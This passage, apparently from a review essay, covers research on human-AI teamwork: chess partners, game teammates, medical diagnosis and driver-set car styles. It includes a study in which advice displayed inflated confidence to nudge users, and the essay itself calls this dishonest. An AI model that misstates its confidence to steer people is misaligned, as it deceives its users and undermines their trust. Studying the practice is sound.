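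In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players played hand-and-brain chess with Maia. On each turn, the person chose whether to name the piece (the brain) or make the move (the hand). Many said that naming the piece gave them more control, which is useful for designing systems that share control. But everyone played with Maia set to 1500, so the study can't show whether people do better with a skill-compatible partner than with a strong one.

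The closest test of that is *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026). Twenty players played a total of 600 games against a human-like engine. Each game began just after one move had been made for the player. That move was an ordinary human one, Stockfish's choice, or the one with the best predicted result if someone of the player's rating took over.

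Among players rated below 2000, the moves chosen with a human follow-up in mind won significantly more games than Stockfish's. The gap was more than 35 percentage points at the lowest level, but there was no difference at the highest levels.

These gaps are much larger than a player would see in normal games, because the researchers used only positions where they expected an advantage of at least 20 points. When they simulated changing a single move in randomly chosen positions, the advantage over Stockfish's move was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. In most positions, the best move also seems to be one that people can follow up.

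How well people follow up on an AI partner's moves varies by partner in other games too. In a cooperative card game described in *The Convention Gap* (2026), plays that people made right after a hint from their AI partner failed 30.8% of the time with one partner and about 8% of the time with two others.

The evidence from human chess players therefore supports the basic idea, at least for weak and average players. No one in these studies has yet played a whole game partnered with one of Hamade's agents.

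### Advice that a person can refuse

In Narayanan's experiment, the player had to accept the move. Most assistants can only make suggestions, and a person who follows some and ignores others may be worse off than with no help.

*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives a small example in which a user chooses between left and right. Going left earns 0.5 for certain. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. An expert would go right twice and earn 1. This user would normally go left and earn 0.5, and would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

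Now add an assistant that always suggests the expert's action, and let *q* be the probability that the user accepts any given suggestion. The user goes left with probability 1 − *q* and earns 0.5. With probability *q* they go right, and their expected earnings at the second choice are then also *q*, because accepted suggestions earn 1 and random choices average zero. In total they can expect

(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*²

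This is less than 0.5 whenever *q* is between 0 and 0.5. A user who accepts a quarter of the suggestions earns about 0.44 on average. The assistant persuades them to start a risky plan often enough to lower their average, but then can't guide them through it. It would do better to suggest going left.

Dieckow and Murena address this by treating the user's habits as part of the environment and finding the suggestions that work best given those habits. They prove that if the model of the user is right, the user will on average do at least as well as they would alone. In a simulated navigation task, this approach scored higher than suggesting the expert's actions, especially when users rarely accepted suggestions. It did worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept. The paper doesn't test the approach with people, so it shows that expert advice can backfire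 but not how often.

An assistant can also change how it presents its advice. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people questions with two possible answers, such as which city a photograph showed. People marked an answer and their confidence on a sliding scale, saw advice on the same scale, and could then change their answer. The advice was right about 80% of the time. People were right 64% to 73% of the time before seeing it, depending on the task, yet they left their answers unchanged about half the time.

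The researchers therefore fitted a model of how people respond to advice and used it to inflate the confidence shown, without changing which answer the advice favored. For example, 70% confidence might be shown as 80%. This improved people's accuracy by about 2% to 6%, according to Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022).

The exaggeration worked because the advice was better than the participants' own judgement and they were not using it enough. If the advice had been worse than their judgement, exaggerating it would have done harm. The researchers produced the "AI" advice by averaging earlier participants' answers, not by using an AI system.

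More recent work gives reason to doubt that the benefit would last. Vodrahalli's participants never found out which answers were right, but participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) got feedback after each question and learned to correct for an AI system that was overconfident or underconfident. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves can shift towards an AI system's, which can make some people worse at judging their own accuracy.

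Inflating confidence is also dishonest, unlike playing a simpler chess move. An assistant that displays 80% when its estimate is 70% gives its user false information. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. They present it as evidence that developers should model the people who use their systems, and the finding supports that.

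### Whether a strong engine with a partner model is enough

A developer could accept all of this and still want to build the strongest possible system, believing that a strong enough one would work out what its partner can do and choose simple moves when needed.

Much of the evidence fits this view. The look-ahead agent, which combines Leela's judgement of positions with Maia's predictions of people, was the best partner in the coin-flip format. In ordinary chess, it planned for juniors who weren't there and used shallower searches than Leela to save time, so its poor results there don't show that partners have to be weak. A product could switch back to Leela when no partner was involved. The network design behind Maia-3 also made Leela stronger by more than 100 rating points, so designing for people doesn't have to compete with designing for strength.

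Strength also matters more as the machine makes more of the moves, because a move that a human would struggle to follow up is less of a problem if the engine also makes the next one. When Narayanan and colleagues simulated games with many interventions, Stockfish's choices eventually became better than moves chosen for a human follow-up. For players rated 2400, this happened once the machine made more than about 5% of the player's moves, compared with about half for players rated 800.

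Strength alone did not give an engine a model of its partner. Leela was much stronger than the tree-search agent but still lost to it in both formats. The tree-search agent contained no strong engine, only a model of how weak players move, and it had the highest score of any agent in hand-and-brain chess. Leela had learned from games against itself, which contain no weak partners, so more training of the same kind would have done little to adapt its play to them.

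Training a partner model requires data about people, and chess has far more than most fields. Maia's developers could draw on more than a billion recorded games, with a rating for every player. The amount of data needed for each individual is falling, and according to Maia Chess, the project's website, its methods can imitate a player's style from 20 games. But those methods start from a model trained on many other players, and few workplaces have a comparable model.

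A developer who compared Hamade's agents only in ordinary chess would have kept Leela and discarded the three better partners. The dispute over whether the strongest system makes the best partner is therefore partly about what "strongest" means. The claim is false if it means strongest when playing alone, and true by definition if it means best with a particular partner. Under the second definition, the developer has to measure team performance to identify the strongest system.

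*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes between an AI system that improves a person's results and a team that does better than either the person or the system alone. In chess, a weak player partnered with an engine that adapts to their level may meet the first, lower standard, but someone who wanted only to win would let the engine play every move. So people who stay in the game usually want something else as well, such as to learn or to make the decisions themselves.

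A model like Maia predicts what a player will do, not what they want. Someone who is trying to improve might ask for the brilliant move, miss the follow-up seven times in ten, and still consider it a good lesson. Making the engine stronger would not reveal that this player prefers an expected value of 55 to one of 73.5. The player would have to say so, and would also have to say whether they like having the engine as a teammate.

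## Choosing between AI teammates in a shared task

Hamade and colleagues judged their skill-compatible engines by results, without asking anyone which partner they preferred. Mayer and colleagues asked people that question, using a game in which a partner that scores well by itself can leave the person with little to do.

### Five agents and a screen of moving targets

In the game, targets cross a circular arena in straight lines, each worth between 0 and 15 points. The person clicks on a target to send an avatar to intercept it, and an AI agent does the same with a second avatar. The two play for a joint score, but only one of them can collect each target. A replacement doesn't appear until the collected target would have left the arena, so clearing the screen quickly brings no extra targets.

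All five agents plan by evaluating every possible sequence of up to three targets and picking the most valuable. They switch plans only when the new one is at least 20% better, because agents that switched more readily seemed erratic to people in pilot tests. The agents differ in how much they take the person's actions into account. The last two columns show how often people chose each agent over the other agent they had tried.

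| Agent | Rule | At most 5 targets | At most 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Goes for the most valuable sequence, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the target the person has clicked and any that the person will collect on the way | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Follows Omit's rule and only goes for targets it can reach in the half of the arena where the person isn't | 49% | 68% |
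| Delay | Follows Omit's rule and pauses before each new target for about as long as the person has recently been pausing | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Follows Omit's rule but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The researchers recruited 300 people online and analyzed the 287 complete responses. Each person played two three-minute rounds with each of two agents, drawn from the five, one round with few targets and one with many. After playing with both agents at each target level, people rated them on eight statements, such as "The bot was fun to play with", and picked the one they preferred. The agents changed color between the two halves of the session, so people had no obvious way to know they were judging the same pair twice.

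### What predicted people's choices

People scored the fewest points alongside the Ignorant agent, which itself scored the most, and they preferred every other agent to it. They chose it at most 29% of the time in any pairing, and when there were many targets, they chose Divide over it by 86% to 14%.

People did care whether their partner was competent. Bottom-Feeder was the favorite when targets were scarce, since it left the valuable ones to the person. With 15 targets on the screen, it passed up valuable targets that nobody else would collect. People then rated it the least competent of the five teammates, and its share of choices fell to 44%.

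Mayer and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model with several measurements from each round to find out what drove the choices. The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted choice, and people preferred agents that scored about as much as they did. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that "stole" targets they had gone for first. Neither score alone had a clear effect.

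Raw scores may still matter. Mayer and colleagues measured evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 7 means that the data are seven times as likely if an effect exists as if it doesn't. For the score gap, the Bayes factors were about 7 with few targets and 272 with many. For the raw scores, they were all between 0.8 and 1.4, so the data were about as likely with an effect as without one.

The experiment also didn't vary the score gap independently. The Ignorant agent combined the most steals with the highest agent scores and the lowest human scores, so people could have objected to any of these. The results for Delay suggest that an even score is not enough. Its designers slowed it to the person's pace to narrow the gap, and people scored highest with it when there were few targets, yet they chose it in only half of its pairings.

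The measurements from the game predicted 62% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. People's ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%, but people gave those ratings just before they chose, and a general liking for one agent could have shaped both.

### What a considerate partner cost

With many targets, teams with Omit did at least as well as teams with the Ignorant agent, because people made up for the points Omit gave up. With few targets, teams with the Ignorant agent did best, and teams with Omit were close behind. Choosing Omit therefore lowered a team's score only slightly when there were few targets, and probably not at all when there were many.

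This is good news for designers, since a small change to the agent's rule made it much more popular with almost no loss of points. People clearly prefer a partner that leaves them a real share of the task when they lose so little by choosing it. The experiment can't show how many points they would give up for such a partner, because the loss was small and didn't affect the $5 each participant received for taking part.

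### Learned and rule-based partners in Hanabi

In experiments with the card game Hanabi, people sometimes preferred a partner they had scored much worse with. Two players build five stacks of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Each can see the other's cards but not their own. A player can use a token to point out all the cards of one color or number in the partner's hand, and three wrongly played cards end the game. Players therefore have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint.

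*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 29 people played three games of Hanabi with each of two AI partners. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer, while Other-Play was trained by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners. Team scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand.

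Three participants scored 24 out of 25 in a game with Other-Play, and all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 experienced players rated Other-Play worse than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players expect a hint to carry meaning and their partner to act on it. One person complained about Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some agents trained with Other-Play also develop private codes that a person could learn only by watching for a long time, such as using a color hint to tell the partner to discard their fifth card.

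A later study, *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), had 94 students play with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. The students rated their partners' cooperativeness at 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 6. They probably rated the learned agent lowest because it played badly, not because they disliked learned partners. It had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents that train with a single partner tend to play badly with anyone else. The students also found out whether each partner was a person or a machine before rating it, which could explain why they rated the person slightly higher than the rule-based agent.

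Siu and colleagues found in 2025 that people can prefer learned partners. Some of the most popular agents, which people rated above SmartBot, were trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages private codes. In its simplest version, the agent acts only on what the game reveals. So people in 2021 were more likely to have disliked Other-Play's obscure conventions than the fact that it had learned the game.

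The 2025 participants earned an extra dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to want a partner that scored well. But excluding an agent that played at random, the correlation between team score and teamwork rating was only 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Obvious blunders may matter more than their effect on the score would suggest. Siu and colleagues, again leaving out the random agent, estimated that a partner's rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each percentage point increase in how often it discards a card it knows it could play. The agents' rates differed by only about half a percentage point, so the estimate implies a gap of 4 or 5 rating points between the best and the worst. The correlation was again about 0.2 in size, and agents that blunder may be unpopular for other reasons too.

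Expert players can also mistake a brilliant move for a blunder. Siu and colleagues suggest that designers either train such moves out of an AI teammate or have someone explain them to its partner beforehand. Removing the moves to keep the partner's trust would lower the AI's task performance, so it makes sense only if the trust is worth more than the moves.

### How much control people want over a teammate

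In all these experiments, people judged agents whose behavior they could not change. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) let participants set an agent's behavior. The task was a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. The team earns a point for each dish.

To make an agent with adjustable habits, McDonald and Gonzalez added terms to its training reward:

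reward = team's points + ω<sub>1</sub> × deliveries + ω<sub>2</sub> × onions + ω<sub>3</sub> × platings

The last three terms count only what the agent does itself. The weights, written ω, changed at random from one training game to the next, and the agent could see them, so it learned to behave under many different weights. A person could later set a weight to −1 ("Discourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or 1 ("Encourage") and get the matching behavior without retraining. The same control set the weights for delivering and plating.

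Random weights also gave the agent practice with more varied play. In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent, set to neutral, and with one trained the usual way, by playing with copies of itself. Teams that included the agent trained on random weights delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens. People also preferred that agent in the same four, so preference and performance can agree.

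In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. They played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings they couldn't see. They then picked a partner for a tenth round. In every kitchen, most picked the one whose settings they could choose.

People enjoyed the controllable partner more even when the score was the same. By the study's estimates, control raised enjoyment by 1.39 points on a 21-step scale, compared with hidden settings, and each extra dish raised it by 1.23. As a rough comparison, having control added slightly more enjoyment than one extra dish per round.

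People enjoyed the controllable partner more than the one with visible, fixed settings, even though they found it no more predictable. The increase in enjoyment was about as large as 1.3 extra dishes would have produced. Making the choice therefore seems to have mattered in itself. People also lowered their ratings when a partner did not follow its settings, and lowered them more when they had chosen the settings themselves.

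These participants earned a bonus for every dish, so a poor setting cost them money. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although another combination would have scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value a predictable partner over a higher score.

Another explanation is that people didn't know which settings were best. They had tried the controls for only three rounds in each kitchen. In the one kitchen where the agent plainly had to do every job, most people encouraged it to do them all, which suggests that people chose the higher score when they could see how to get it. Researchers could distinguish a preference from a mistake by telling people the average score for each setting before they chose.

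### When a person's share costs too much

A preference for taking part does no harm if it means a team delivers one soup fewer, but in medicine it could mean more wrong diagnoses. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the general problem that if an AI system is more accurate than a person, the person can improve simply by always following its advice. It is then unclear why the person should be involved at all, unless there are legal or ethical reasons.

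Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but did worse, by 0.23, than the better of the two working alone.

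The result depended heavily on which of the two was stronger:

- Where people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46 over the people alone.
- Where the AI system was better, adding a person made things worse, with a *g* of −0.54 compared with the AI system alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, four points below the AI alone. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule the AI.

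*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the same researchers' 2024 analysis, using AI agents to find and analyse the studies. It covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. The October 2026 release draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it doesn't show that teams are getting worse. If AI systems continue to improve, though, they will outperform people in more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found that combinations did worse than the AI alone in such tasks.

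These averages come mostly from experiments in which the AI system gave input and a person made the final decision, an arrangement used in more than 95% of the combinations in the 2024 analysis. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI system in advance, and their combined result was positive but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results, though they warn that those studies may have differed in other ways. In Mayer's game, Divide gave the person a separate part of the arena, and people liked it best when there were plenty of targets. Giving people their own part of the task may therefore sometimes both suit their preferences and improve the result.

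People in most of these experiments also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 figures and found that most of the experiments didn't tell participants whether they had been right. When people got both this feedback and explanations from the AI system, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. Explanations without feedback were associated with the pair doing worse than the better of the two alone.

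Some human-AI teams do better than either member alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answering questions with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions GPT-4o could not solve by itself, so they did more than copy its answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases, in which groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems because people and machines made different errors.

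The objection is harder to answer when an AI system far outperforms people. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that month, which compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reported 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

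The study compared the system with physicians but did not test how well physicians perform when working with it. A physician who accepted all of the system's answers would match its 83%, and one who overruled it only when it was wrong would do better.

The hotel reviews suggest how much accuracy a less skilful combination might lose. In that task, people with AI help closed 14 of the 18 points between their own accuracy and the machine's. If physicians closed the same share of a 47-point gap, they would be right in about 73% of the very hard cases, making ten more wrong diagnoses per hundred than the system alone. This is only an illustration, since physicians have expertise that the novices judging hotel reviews lacked. But a hospital would need to know the real figure before letting physicians' preferences decide how much of the work they do.

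### When wanting to take part is reason enough

Developers may often be able to give people a teammate they like without lowering the team's performance. A developer who finds that people dislike a high-scoring agent should first look for one like Omit, which yields to the person with almost no loss in team performance. The developer faces a hard choice between preference and performance only when every agent that people like lowers the team's performance.

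A lower result is easiest to accept when little depends on it. People tend to choose between partners on little evidence. Mayer's participants had spent three minutes with each agent, and some of McDonald and Gonzalez's participants may have picked poor settings by mistake. In a game, people can try a different partner next time, but a patient may not get a second chance after a wrong diagnosis.

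The person also needs to value the activity for its own sake. Hanabi players who let a program choose every card might score more points, but they would no longer be playing the game themselves. Someone filing a tax return usually just wants the right figure and has little reason to accept a worse one just to have helped. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that in low-stakes settings where AI teams already outperform people, the main reason to include people may be to satisfy their preferences.

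Finally, the person who makes the choice should be the one who bears the consequences. A physician may enjoy diagnosis as much as others enjoy card games, but the patient suffers from the errors. The physician can choose the more enjoyable of two equally accurate arrangements, but enjoyment can't justify one that gets ten more diagnoses in a hundred wrong.

A patient who wants a physician to make the decision bears the risk of that choice. The stakes are high, but an adult who understands the risk can reasonably accept a less accurate diagnosis to have a person in charge. To choose well, the patient would need to know how often diagnoses are right when the AI system works alone and when a physician has the final say. Microsoft's study measured only the first, and only in simulated cases.

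## Driving systems with a style the driver can set

While a patient who accepts a less accurate diagnosis to have a physician in charge bears most of that risk alone, a driver who sets a car to go faster also puts passengers, other drivers and pedestrians at risk. Carmakers already sell such settings, so what drivers want and how much of it they should get are practical questions.

### How people want to be driven

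Basu and colleagues studied how people want to be driven in 2017, when the usual assumption was that a car should drive like its owner. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated track. On a later day, they rode as passengers through some of the same maneuvers in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out jitter from the simulator's controls so that people would not recognize their own driving.

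Each style got a defensiveness score based on features such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in a turn. The styles people rated highest were significantly more defensive than their own. Depending on the maneuver, 80% to 93% of participants preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with the style people believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

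Preferences varied a good deal. Six of the 15 people never preferred another style to their own. The preference for defensive driving was significant in only two of the four test maneuvers. In another, several people had driven more cautiously than the defensive car and didn't like the result. One said of their own driving that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The main statistical test also treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

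Later work has not settled whether drivers prefer a style like their own. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, cite Ma and Zhang (2021) among those who argue that drivers do. For the opposing view, they cite Basu's experiment and one from 2016 as showing that all drivers want a more defensive car. That overstates Basu's result, because six participants were content with their own style.

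A carmaker could reasonably start with a default somewhat more cautious than most people's driving and let each person move it.

### Learning from a driver's corrections

A carmaker could also learn from what people do while the car is driving. Schwager and colleagues, a team led by Porsche engineers, tried this with a predictive cruise control, which controls speed but not steering. It uses a map of the road ahead, slows for curves and never exceeds the speed limit. The driver can override it with the pedals or change the target speed with a lever. The production version does not store these corrections, so a driver who dislikes its speed at a particular junction has to correct it on every trip.

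In an earlier study on real roads, the team had found that most such corrections were matters of taste and that drivers made them at particular places. Someone might speed up in two curves on the way to work and leave similar curves alone. The new algorithm therefore changes the speed location by location:

1. It records where the driver pressed a pedal and how fast the car then went.
2. It stretches each correction backwards along the road, because people react late.
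3. It adjusts the speeds in the stretched section so that they join the rest of the drive without a jump.
4. It averages the driver's speeds with the system's own and smooths the result.
5. It uses the new speeds as the system's plan for the next drive, and repeats the process if the driver makes more corrections.

For the second step, let *d* be a point in the correction and *d*<sub>end</sub> the point where it ends, both measured in meters along the road. The algorithm moves *d* to

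*d* − 0.5 × (*d*<sub>end</sub> − *d*)

If the driver pressed the accelerator from 100 to 140 meters, the start moves back to 80 meters and the end stays at 140. The start can't move back by more than the distance the car would travel in three seconds, and the algorithm stretches the interval less near sharp curves.

The averaging step is simpler:

new speed = (system's speed + driver's speed) / 2

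Suppose the system slows to 80 km/h where the driver would like 90, and the driver presses the accelerator to reach 90. On the next drive, the car does 85. If the driver speeds up to 90 again, the car does 87.5 on the drive after that, but if the driver accepts 85, it stays at 85. The team averages the two speeds because people tend to overcorrect when annoyed. Changes made with the lever are more deliberate, so the algorithm copies them in full.

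The learned speed can exceed the legal limit, although the original system's speed never did. If the limit is 100 and the driver speeds up to 110, the car will drive at 105 on the next drive without anyone touching a pedal. If the driver sets 110 with the lever, it will drive at 110.

### What the drivers thought of it

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance, recruited internally, tested the system in a moving simulator on a 4.5-kilometer rural road. Each drove first with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one, which had learned from their earlier corrections. Satisfaction scores run from 1 to 5, where 5 is the best.

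| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with speed and acceleration | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Share of driving time with a pedal correction | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| Share of driving time with a changed target speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Share of driving time with either | 54.7% | 23.0% |

Forty of the 43 were happier with the adaptive system's speed. The pedal figures are a better guide than the target-speed figures to how much correcting people still wanted to do, because some of the fall in the target-speed figures comes from how the team counted. Those figures include the whole time a change was in force and, for the adaptive system, leave out changes it had already learned.

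Everyone tried the adaptive system second, when they knew the road and the controls better. The team had also told them that the systems adjusted to their preferences in some way, and in Denisova and Cairns's experiments, being told that a game adapts was enough to make players more immersed. Still, expectation alone is unlikely to explain why pedal corrections fell by nearly half. The team also asked drivers whether they liked the personalized result, which it says most earlier work had not done.

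The most common complaint was that the car didn't show why it was driving at a particular speed. It might display a limit and a target speed of 70 km/h but drive at a different speed because of an earlier correction. Several people gave this as their main reason for rating the ordinary system higher overall, although they preferred the adaptive system's speeds. The algorithm also learned from accidental pedal presses, and the drivers affected found the resulting changes irritating to undo.

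On real roads, the software would have to tell whether a driver is correcting its style or an error. Tesla's plan to learn drivers' "implied preferences" faces the same difficulty. Schwager and colleagues avoided it by leaving such errors out of the simulation. They propose to classify corrections automatically and to learn only from those a driver makes consistently over many trips. Consistency alone would not be enough, because a driver will also make the same correction every morning if the car keeps misreading the same sign.

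### Setting a style with words or a slider

Other researchers would let people ask for a style directly. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive My Way*, trained a driving model that takes three kinds of input: camera images, a profile of the user and an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". They collected questionnaires and simulated drives from 30 people and trained the software to link each person's profile to that person's driving. An instruction then shifts the model's training reward:

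reward = *w*<sub>s</sub> × safety + *w*<sub>e</sub> × efficiency + *w*<sub>c</sub> × comfort

The weights, written *w*, depend on the style the user asks for. An aggressive instruction raises the weight on efficiency and the preferred speed. The safety term rewards the car for keeping its time to collision (how long until it would hit something if nothing changed) above a threshold, and an aggressive instruction lowers that threshold.

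In simulation, aggressive instructions made the car faster but less successful. It averaged 7.7 meters per second and succeeded on 67.4% of routes, compared with 6.2 meters per second and 71.6% under conservative instructions. The researchers ended a route at the first collision, so crashes weigh heavily in the success rate. In emergency-braking scenes, asking for aggressive driving cut the overall driving score from 95.1 to 84.0 for one driver's profile, but only from 98.6 to 96.7 for another.

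A simpler version of the model fixed the three weights and varied only the thresholds. Its success rate was about 71% whatever the instruction, but its aggressive and conservative driving looked much alike. In this system, at least, users got a clearly different aggressive style only when the designers gave up some safety.

Sliders are less ambiguous than words. In Liu, Liu and colleagues' *STAGE* (2026), the user sets a slider to a number, and higher numbers mean more aggressive driving. The software learns the scale from pairs of maneuvers, using the Bradley–Terry formula to give the probability that one is more aggressive than the other. To save labor, the maneuvers are compared by a scoring rule that gives more points for speed, heavy throttle use and closeness to other cars. Researchers elsewhere use the Bradley–Terry formula to measure preferences, but here it only sets the slider's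 scale, and users express their preference by moving the slider.

Both projects rest on the assumption that people want a car that drives as they do. Wang's ten evaluators gave the model high marks for how closely its driving resembled each driver's own, but many of Basu's participants would not have wanted a close resemblance. A slider lets people move away from their own style once they have experienced it as passengers.

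### How much people want the car to decide

A car could also choose the style itself, with or without asking. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people how much they would let an in-car agent do for them. The survey covered 14 functions and offered five levels:

- 0: the person does the task without help.
- 1: the person does it with suggestions from the system.
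- 2: the system does it if the person approves.
- 3: the system does it unless the person vetoes it.
- 4: the system does it.

Most averages fell between 1 and 2. People were happiest to hand over weather updates (2.77) and cabin lighting (2.48). Overtaking averaged 1.48 and setting off 1.07. Changing the driving mode averaged 1.73, so a typical respondent would want the car to suggest a new style, or ask before adopting it. That fits the complaints about Porsche's silent adjustments.

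For anyone designing a setting, the variation in preferred levels matters more than the averages. Differences between functions accounted for 20% of the variation, and differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% came from each person's views about particular functions, mixed with noise. For example, someone may want the car to pick the parking space but never to touch the music. A single autonomy setting for the whole car would miss much of this variation, but asking customers 14 separate questions would annoy them.

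Nearly all respondents lived in Germany, and they judged the functions from a short label, without a description of the driving situation. Zepf and colleagues expect that people may accept more autonomy once they have experienced its benefits. The survey is therefore better evidence about how to introduce such an agent than about what people will want after using one for a year.

### Tesla's speed profiles

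Tesla has deployed driver-set styles more widely than anyone else, though not as an experiment. Version 14 of its driver-assistance software, released in 2025, replaced the maximum-speed setting with five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max.

The profiles' behavior can change markedly from one software update to the next, according to *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some owners found Standard too fast, while others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. A profile may therefore start to drive differently after a driver has chosen it, even if the driver changes no settings. When Tesla declined in August 2026 to bring back the maximum-speed setting, owners replied that the wrong speed was a common reason for taking over.

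In October 2025, within weeks of Mad Max's release, David Shepardson of Reuters reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, was asking Tesla about the mode. Drivers had written on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Tesla didn't answer Reuters, but it reposted a message recommending the mode to people who were running late. NHTSA said in a statement that responsibility lay with "the human behind the wheel".

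The agency had opened a wider investigation earlier that month. NHTSA (2025) listed 58 reports of traffic violations with the system engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, among about 2.9 million cars. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. The agency wanted to know whether the system's unexpected moves left drivers enough time to step in.

In December 2025, when the count had reached 80, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions. Its examples of the alleged defect included red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings, but not speeding. The answers were originally due on January 19, 2026, but the agency postponed the deadline for some of them to February and then to March 9 (Electrek, 2026). In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 13 to answer the question about its software changes.

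In June 2026 two US senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, urged NHTSA to make companies report traffic violations that don't end in a crash, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026). Without such reports, a driving profile that routinely speeds would show up in the agency's crash data only after it had hurt someone or damaged something. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition included three videos, and the agency listed no crashes or injuries. A robotaxi's passenger doesn't supervise the driving, so the agency can't give its usual answer that the human behind the wheel is responsible.

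Tesla released its assisted-driving system in China on December 4, 2026, for "select models", according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). It is not yet clear whether drivers there can set a maximum speed. They must supervise the car throughout, as in the United States. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *特斯拉辅助驾驶入华* (2026) that early road tests found weaknesses in recognizing bus lanes and low obstacles.

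Tesla drivers still have some control over their speed, because they can change profile, press a pedal or take over. But they are liable for the speed the profile selects, and Tesla can change what each profile does. A maximum-speed setting would let drivers rule out a speeding fine in advance, instead of having to watch the speedometer and react each time.

### What a faster setting costs other people

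The person who chose the car's profile pays any speeding fine, but other people bear the risk of injury. Suppose a child runs out 28 meters ahead of a car that needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 meters per second squared, about what a car can manage on a dry road. At 50 km/h, the car stops just in time. At 60 km/h, it is still doing about 40 km/h when it reaches the child.

Over a 5-kilometer trip, the faster setting would have saved the driver one minute. If the car hit a child, a driver in a modern car would suffer very little of the injury, and the child has no say in the setting. Following distance also lets the driver benefit while someone else bears most of the risk, but that person is usually in the car ahead and has some protection.

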